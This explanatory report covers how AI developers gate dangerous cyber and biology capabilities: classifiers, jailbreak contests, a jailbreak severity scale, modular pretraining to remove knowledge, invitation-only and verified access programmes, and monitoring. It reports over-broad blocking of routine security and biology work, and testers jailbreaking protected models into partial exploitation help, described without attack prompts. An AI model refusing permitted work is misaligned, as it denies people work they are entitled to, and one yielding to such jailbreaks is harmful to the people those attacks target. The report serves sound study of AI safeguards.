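Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average did little to reassure people whose work fell in the guarded subjects. CSO reported that Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, saw Fable send routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic lists incident response as benign. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad.

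Anthropic deliberately made Fable's restrictions on biology broad. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but after testing Mythos 5, it doubted that this was enough. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and planned to narrow the block later.

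At the end of June, Anthropic made its cyber classifiers stricter in response to a newly reported jailbreak, which caused more false alarms in ordinary coding. After that, the company mostly loosened its safeguards. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.1 had a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but its classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology.

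A classifier may block less because it has become more accurate or because it has become more permissive. Anthropic says the safeguards on 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, which would mean that most of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The September change came partly from a policy decision by Anthropic to allow searches for flaws in source code. In November, users of the public version could do much work that the same classifier system would have blocked in June.

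### How serious is a jailbreak?

A successful jailbreak could give Fable users some of Mythos's capabilities, so Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses before the launch. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same protections as Fable. They found two jailbreaks, each limited to one fairly simple task. They did not find a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier method and got the protected Opus model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

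The AI Security Institute made faster progress against Fable's own safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. Contest participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, so the institute's result is probably a better guide to what a well-equipped attacker could do. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand continuous attack by top experts for several days, not indefinitely.

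Developers and governments had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. This mattered in June 2026, when a report by Amazon researchers led to the suspension of both models for more than two weeks. Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

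Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
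- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another known jailbreak.

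Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was made public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been real and the jailbreak would have received a more serious rating. A jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so there is no capability gain.

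Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense if the aim is to focus effort on the jailbreaks that add danger. It also means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak, because other models have caught up. If every developer excused a weakness because its rivals' models could do the same thing, all of them might leave it unfixed. Whoever does the scoring also has a lot of influence, because they choose the comparison. The floor stops a developer from arguing a rating down after adding up the scores, but not from setting the capability gain at zero too readily.

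By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. It described a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find and use, works across many tasks and unlocks a model that greatly helps attackers.

### Specially trained variants

Anthropic's two versions share the same weights and differ almost entirely in the safeguards outside them. OpenAI has also offered variants trained specially for security work, including GPT-5.4-Cyber. Extra training can teach a model to accept requests that the public version refuses, and it may also make the model better at the work. The developer then doesn't have to rely only on switching filters on or off for approved users.

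Making a separate model for each specialism adds work, because the developer must train, test and run each one and repeat the process when the general model improves. The public version can also retain most of the dangerous ability. If that ability comes from general programming skill, as Carlini and colleagues believed of Mythos Preview, the public model has it too and merely refuses to use it.

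OpenAI's later cyber variants are strong. mtslive reported in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that GPT-5.5-Cyber and a late version of Mythos Preview, on their best attempts, both took over an entire simulated company network built by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic lists scores of 61 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, but the scores come from different sets of tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the two models. These results also do not show how much of the variants' performance comes from special training and how much from the underlying model.

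### Removable capabilities

Classifiers and refusals leave the dangerous ability inside the model. Anthropic judged in June that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Training a separate model for each group of users, without the data that group should not benefit from, would be a more thorough solution, but it would be far too expensive at the scale of the leading models.

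Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get much the same result from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, changes the feed-forward blocks, which are components found in every layer of a standard language model. GRAM keeps a large core block in each layer and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is the sum of whatever is switched on:

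h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

The training data has labels for sensitive subjects. When the model trains on a virology paper, both the core and the virology module process the text. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the rest of the network only some of the time, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the module. On general text, training always adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module, which teaches the core to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for most users and leave it on for approved virologists. Because each module can be on or off, a single model with four modules has 16 possible configurations.

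Roland and colleagues score GRAM on each subject by how far through training an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reaches the same performance. A score of 1 means GRAM matches the fully trained ordinary model on that subject. A lower score means it performs worse, which is the aim for a subject the developer has removed.

The first GRAM experiment used a model of 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four story topics treated as the sensitive subjects. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics meant to be kept, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one removed topic, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Scores for removed topics stay well above zero partly because general language skill helps with any story.

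A more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM nearly matched the filtered models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed, and training took a fifth as much computation. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on a small sample of about half a million tokens. This brought back most of the knowledge removed by unlearning, a rival technique that tries to erase knowledge after training. Knowledge removed by GRAM was about as hard to restore as knowledge removed by filtering.

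GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels. When half the training data was unlabeled, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtered models scored 0.85 because they had learned from unlabeled sensitive material. This could matter a great deal in practice, since no developer can label everything on the internet correctly. LoRA, a method that takes less compute and adds small trainable parts to a finished model, matched GRAM when a user needed one subject but generally performed worse when several were switched on together.

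In a last set of experiments, the researchers trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removal became more effective as the models grew, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, except for one odd result for retained virology at the largest size. The researchers trained the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and even these are small by commercial standards. They measured how well the models predicted text but did not test whether anyone could use them to do harm. They also did not study the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

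GRAM would give a developer less freedom to change its restrictions after training. Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by 85 per cent two months after launch by adjusting its classifiers, whereas GRAM fixes the boundaries between modules during training. Those boundaries are also coarse. Fable distinguishes between repairing a flaw and exploiting it, but removing a module that held all of a model's cybersecurity knowledge would remove both abilities.

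Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to remove a dangerous ability cleanly when it overlaps heavily with a useful one. Removal looks difficult in cybersecurity if skill at writing exploits grows out of skill at writing code. Biology may be more promising because it involves more specialised facts, but Mythos 5 did well on the viral shell test without any training for it. The method could be most valuable for open-weight models, whose developers could delete a module before publication instead of relying on safeguards that users can remove.

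## Partners chosen by invitation

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had already chosen the first members of Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared the model. Many of them had been using it for several weeks. Most other organisations had no way to apply. They learned that day that the model could find flaws in widely used software, but they could not use it to check their own.

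### Who was on the list

Most of the eleven outside launch partners make software or hardware that other companies depend on: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects, and JPMorganChase is a bank. More than 40 other organisations received access in April, but Anthropic did not name them.

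On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains more fully how it chose them. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had mostly lacked. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

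This criterion favours suppliers. A little-known company whose code runs in hospital equipment around the world could qualify, while a much larger company that mainly uses other people's software might not. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate, and "affect" could mean anything from a leaked email address to a long power cut. Some known members also do not obviously fit the criterion, although Anthropic applied the figure only to most partners. For example, PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 11 June that Fifth Third, a regional American bank, had received an invitation.

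### Terms and cost

Partners could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs, secure the computers on their networks and run penetration tests. A penetration test may involve the same work by the model as a criminal attack, so the limit to defensive use depends heavily on partners being honest about whose systems they are testing.

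It also depends on nobody stealing the partner's account. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting, but the announcement did not list them. Anthropic has since published requirements for the access tier that Glasswing members joined in October, including background checks, managed devices with malware protection, and phishing-resistant login methods. Existing members can keep using their earlier models under their existing terms, so these requirements may not be the ones the founding partners had to meet.

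Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. An equal split among the first 50 or so organisations would give each about $2 million, though Anthropic did not say how it would divide the credits. After the credits, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those rates, a company that had the model read a billion tokens of code and write 100 million tokens in reply would pay $37,500. A bank could easily afford this, unlike many volunteer projects. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Cost was still a secondary barrier, since a company could not buy access without an invitation.

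### Banks and European governments

Banks were among the first to ask for access. JPMorganChase was the only one Anthropic had named, but a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been a member from the start, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told analysts in April that his bank also had permission. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (24 April 2026) added Goldman Sachs and Citigroup to the banks reported to have access. Several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters they knew of no European institution with access.

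Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that British financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). A source told Reuters that the company was still running security checks on the rollout and that it might take days or weeks. Nearly eight weeks after White's statement, Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) described the telecoms company BT as the first UK company to confirm that it had joined the project. British banks may have joined without saying so, but the public evidence suggests that the rollout was slower than White had expected.

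European officials had similar trouble. Drawing on Politico, heise online's *Anthropic* reported that Europe's security authorities had little access and had to rely on the media and conversations with American colleagues. The European Parliament arranged a hearing on the model for 6 May. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reported that Anthropic declined to attend because of the "short notice". The company was privately telling officials that European access would come "soon", according to The Next Web.

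On 12 May, Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the restriction could increase security risks in Europe and deepen its dependence on American technology. The article, which Clawdbytes (2026) reposted, quotes two French members of the European Parliament. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin demanded access "on equal terms". Sandro Gozi said Europe could not rely on private companies, or on decisions made elsewhere, to understand its own weaknesses. A week later, Payment Expert (2026) reported that the group still included no European institutions and that the US government had intervened on national security grounds. If the government did intervene, Anthropic was not entirely free to meet these demands.

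In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had offered the EU access. It also reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The Europeans' complaint was strongest about their own software. A European bank benefits when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, whether or not the bank is on the list. But neither company can repair the bank's payment system, and several American banks had a head start of weeks in checking theirs. The complaint that governments had been shut out does not fully apply to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April.

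The June expansion gave some Europeans access without giving Europe any control over it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that European defenders need alternatives because the US government can restrict access on its own, as it did later that month.

### Open-source maintainers

From the beginning, open-source maintainers could apply to join Glasswing through a separate Anthropic programme, Claude for Open Source. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project also contacted some maintainers directly, including Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used in very many programs and devices. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he gladly accepted the offer.

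"I signed the contract for getting access, but then nothing happened," he wrote, in a passage quoted by bubbles.town. Weeks later, he heard there had been a hiccup. Somebody else with access eventually scanned curl and sent the project a report. A post on anderegg.ca (2026) called it wild that a project like curl had not received the access it was promised.

Stenberg did not think he had missed much. The scan turned up one minor vulnerability, and he called the excitement about Mythos primarily marketing. His experience is still useful evidence about the selection process, because curl fits Anthropic's criteria about as well as any project could. Anthropic also had a partner whose job was to bring such projects in, yet curl's lead developer never got to use the model. A scan by somebody else is also less useful than direct access, since a maintainer with the model can ask follow-up questions,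 rule out false alarms and test a repair.

Anthropic later relied more on doing the scanning itself. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (8 October 2026), it offers projects regular free scans by its strongest models. Curl joined, and Stenberg confirmed that 41 of the 45 findings were real problems. But in *curl on OSS-Scanner* he complains that the reports are far too long. Volunteers still have to fix the flaws, and 11 of the bugs were waiting for attention when he wrote.

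### Secrecy about members

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. One reasonable argument for keeping the list private is that anyone who wanted to steal access to Mythos could use a full list to look for the member with the weakest security. Some members may also not want customers to know that they are searching their own products for serious flaws.

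The secrecy was uneven, though, because some members announced themselves and anonymous sources revealed others. An attacker could learn many of the names this way, while a rejected organisation could not compare itself with those that had succeeded. Anthropic's April and June announcements gave no reasons for refusals and no way to appeal. If a bank was not a member, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had rejected it, had not reached it yet, or had never considered it.

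Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (9 June 2026) reports that organisations had responded by spending two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying tends to favour organisations with money and contacts, which may have little to do with how many people depend on their code.

### Partners with other interests

Anthropic had business ties with several of the companies it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. Amazon and Google were major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced investments in November 2025. Google also competes with Anthropic as a seller of AI models. Its inclusion is some evidence that Anthropic was not using Glasswing to hold back rivals, but Google's stake in Anthropic weakens that evidence.

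None of this shows that Anthropic chose badly. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, so an independent panel would almost certainly have picked them too. When one of them fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to hundreds of millions of devices, including those of organisations that will never be invited. Starting with a few such suppliers also means fewer accounts to monitor and fewer people who could leak details of an unfixed flaw. Willison, who was not a partner, accepted on the day of the launch that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

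The supplier argument is weaker for the security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks protect many customers, which is a good reason to include them, but they also compete with firms that had to wait. A security company with early access can improve its products and advertise the fact. Axios reported that security vendors were rushing to get the models into their products, and raised the possibility that outsiders would be unable to match what those with access could build. The argument also does not clearly justify putting one bank ahead of another, since a bank mostly repairs code that only it uses.

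Anthropic later gave these companies a larger role. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) describes plans to build the model into partners' security products. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. This would let a small hospital benefit from Mythos without the expertise or security controls to run it, and it is probably safer than giving the hospital an account. But it means some organisations without access would buy the results from companies that have it.

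Anthropic has a commercial interest in selective access. Axios observed that it lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous skills away from the public while still earning money from them. The June expansion came one day after Anthropic announced its plan to list on the stock market, as 9to5Mac (2026) noted. A list of well-known partners is useful to a company about to sell shares, though the timing proves nothing about how Anthropic chose them.

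Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public-sector organizations might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also choose the members, which would address the conflict more directly than any assurance from Anthropic. More simply, Anthropic could have published the criteria before choosing anyone and let someone with no business ties to the applicants review refusals.

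### From a list to applications

OpenAI relied less on invitations. Axios reported that by June it was vetting security researchers and organisations that wanted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Its September release of GPT-6 Astra was closer to Glasswing, because only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. OpenAI decides who gets access under either method, but those who apply can at least expect an answer.

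Anthropic's forecasts suggested that a hand-picked list could not last. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the 200 Glasswing members were at most about one in a thousand of those in need. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. On 6 October, Anthropic opened Mythos to applications through a programme with three access tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved into the least restricted tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants to that tier, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* exempts Glasswing members from reapproval for current models.

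The same help page finally gave general reasons for refusing an organisation. Anthropic may be unable to verify who it is, or may judge that its main business is not defence. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, which could count against every applicant from a particular country. Applicants can use these reasons to guess why they were refused, but publishing them does not commit Anthropic to explaining individual decisions. The page now lets a rejected applicant reapply after seven days, with stronger evidence if it has any. It describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

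## Verified applicants and the conditions they accept

A trusted access programme is an ongoing scheme in which users apply, prove who they are and receive a model with fewer restrictions. The Machine Herald (2026) reported that OpenAI announced one for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak, a name it also uses for its security products.

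Little public information is available about the programme's growth. Tech Jacks Solutions said the programme had reached thousands of verified defenders by April, but it got the programme's name wrong, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### Applying to Daybreak

A freelance malware researcher whose requests keep getting refused can apply to Daybreak if she is at least 18, has a paid plan and lives in a region where OpenAI offers it. Before OpenAI checks her identity, she must turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login credential. OpenAI accepts only certified keys whose credential cannot be copied off the device. She can use a passkey saved on her phone as her second way of signing in, but not as the hardware key.

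The applicant then shows a government ID. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona runs this check and that OpenAI also looks at other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI weighs the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. If OpenAI turns her down, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or tell her what the checks found.

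In OpenAI's Codex app, an approved applicant has to switch on a Daybreak toggle before sending a request, or the model will refuse it as it would for someone without approval.

One of a company's administrators must submit its application. OpenAI may ask about the company's security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Once OpenAI approves the company, the workspace owner chooses which employees get access. For the API, an owner must turn Daybreak on for a specific project other than the default. The company's software then selects the tier in each request by setting the field access_programs.cyber to daybreak_blue or daybreak_red. An employee who uses the wrong project or omits this field should therefore not get reduced refusals.

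OpenAI introduced the hardware-key rule for individuals after the programme had begun. According to Biometric Update, existing members had to comply from 1 September 2026 or return to standard access. OpenAI's help page now gives the deadline as 1 October. Companies go through a separate process, but an individual member who belongs to a small business workspace still needs a key. The rule makes a stolen password much less useful, but a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

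### Blue and Red

Daybreak has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Blue for most security teams. It covers secure code review, malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws by importance and checking that patches work. Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities, and only organisations can apply for it. The tiers also differ in which models relax their refusals:

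| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

So the freelance researcher gets no extra help from OpenAI's strongest general models, however well she proves her identity. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6 Cyber, even a Red organisation needs another approval, and its API requests must come from internet addresses it has registered in advance.

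Neither tier removes every safeguard. OpenAI may still block a request that looks offensive, high-risk or too ambiguous, or send it to a fallback model. Members are not allowed to test a system without its owner's permission.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October. It now has three tiers, which all include Mythos 5.2 but with different safeguards. Defense Access is for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, and covers up to 75 people in an organisation. Specialized Access is for teams with permission to run test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and covers up to 25 people. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation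 for that tier.

The freelance researcher would do better here in one respect, because Defense Access would let her use Anthropic's most capable cyber model, though not for exploit development. She would show a physical photo ID, perhaps take a live selfie, and describe her work.

Red Team applicants must show a record of security work. A testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with offensive security certificates, have public information about its services, and provide a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements are a much better basis for a decision than stated intentions, but they exclude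 talented testers at a new company that has no accreditation or credit yet.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applicants in two days and Red Team applicants in two weeks, although high demand has caused it to miss the second target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait.

At every tier, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent.

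Biologists apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate Anthropic scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. The biology safeguards stay on for applicants approved for security work, as in Anthropic's separate configurations of Mythos 5.

### Dividing up biology

OpenAI has several routes for biologists. Trusted Access for Biology Research opens its main models to vetted organisations, which must show that their research fits their institution's mission. Organisations that want OpenAI's most capable biology model apply for GPT-Rosalind instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April. At launch, only American enterprise customers could apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that they needed a research purpose with clear public benefit, controls against abuse,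 and a secure environment limited to approved users. An update to OpenAI's announcement in September opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

In May, OpenAI extended access to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a further scheme that gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks anything associated with weapons.

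Even after verifying a biologist's credentials, a developer must decide which questions the model should answer. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose dividing biological content into three sets. The narrowest, Catastrophe Avoidance, includes ways to obtain live high-risk pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse questions about this content even from most verified scientists, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity researchers who test safeguards. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) includes detailed methods for engineering viruses, and verified researchers should be able to ask about them. Related Biology is open to everyone. It contains ordinary biology and harmless questions about alarming subjects, so that a model cannot do well just by refusing every question that contains the word "bioweapon".

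Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions for the benchmark, and the team put them to 52 models, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the two restricted sets, the most of any model, but answered only 76.3 per cent of those in the open set. Most of its mistakes in the open set were on questions close to the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent of the restricted questions.

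In the test, the person asking was assumed to be a member of the public. Verified researchers should be able to use 149 of the 398 restricted questions, so the right response to more than a third of them depends on who is asking. A single refusal policy for everyone will lead to wrong responses to many of these questions.

A model may be able to refuse a larger share of dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, its refusal rate on the restricted sets had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while its answers to harmless questions had barely changed.

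One developer's tiers do little to limit access to another developer's model, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and a group of six models answered 388. Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct, so these counts probably overstate how much a would-be attacker would gain by trying other models. Still, an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can turn to another developer's model.

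Developers also need to know what a model will do when they relax its outer safeguards for an approved user. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests about evading screening once testers switched off the separate classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests. With the full public safeguards on, every version refused them all.

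### The conditions

Approved users accept duties that ordinary customers mostly don't have, the most basic being to stay within the permitted use. Daybreak members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the activities in their approved application and makes most of them cover third parties' claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. These rules should discourage a legitimate company from letting its staff go beyond what its contract allows. They are less likely to detect a criminal, because a model usually can't determine who owns the server it has been asked to attack. Honest users also have more paperwork, and must tell OpenAI whenever the details in their application change.

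Logs give investigators a starting point, and both companies' programmes use named projects and workspaces to separate sensitive work from everything else, which should make it easier to trace an unusual pattern to a team. Anthropic also requires Defense members to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys. A leaked key will therefore soon stop working, but companies have to rebuild any automated tools that rely on long-lived keys.

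Anthropic's 30-day retention of prompts and answers is meant to catch misuse spread over many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through, and also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

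Applicants who accept outside review give up some confidentiality. A law firm may have no right to show a client's documents to a reviewer, and a security team's prompts may describe unrepaired security holes in its own network.

Anthropic's answer is to run the monitoring on data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. More than 100 customers helped design the system, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated checks look across sessions for attempts at serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfers. The customer also needs people to handle the warnings, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs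 stay in your cloud*.

This is a reasonable way to catch an outsider using a bank's account, since the bank wants to know about it. It would work less well if the customer itself were misusing the model, or if the employee misusing it also read the warnings. OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, sends the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing it. OpenAI now requires it for GPT-6 Cyber if a project keeps no data. The developer at least learns that something may be wrong, but it has less evidence for judging whether an alarm is false.

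Anthropic's system was still not available when the company released Mythos 5.2 in November. Until it is, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had an exemption from data retention can keep the exemption. Some of the customers with the fewest restrictions are therefore also exempt from the monitoring that Anthropic considers necessary for everyone else. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can currently join the programme only with an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings.

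Both companies limit sharing. Daybreak members may not resell their access, pass it to outsiders or build it into a product for customers. Anthropic counts the people with access to its two higher tiers in its developer console, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. These limits make it harder to turn one approved account into a service for strangers, but they also hinder security firms, which work for clients. Anthropic requires these firms to apply separately for each service, and their customers may receive finished reports or patches but may not prompt the model. Anthropic has also begun to accept defensive products, provided customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

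The penalty for breaking any of these rules is loss of access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI can end a biology customer's access without a refund. Someone who had to show a passport should find it harder to return under another name than someone who only needed an email address. Customers can also lose access through no fault of their own, as they did during Anthropic's model suspension in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. A security team that relies on one of these models therefore needs a second way to do the work.

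OpenAI removes individual members for lapses in account security as well as for misuse. A member who switches off Advanced Account Security must turn it back on, repeat the identity check and apply again, and approval is not guaranteed.

### Known users, unknown intentions

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person, and perhaps where she works, but not what she will do later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and will work alongside other safeguards.

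In biology, a user's intent can be hard to judge even after the fact. In September, Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reported that Anthropic had blocked several scientists whose research with Claude could have helped someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic could not determine whether they meant any harm. Proof that they were scientists would not have settled this, because a scientist with bad intentions and one with an unusual but worthwhile project may ask for the same thing. Blocking them may have been prudent, but some or all of them may have lost a useful tool even though they meant no harm.

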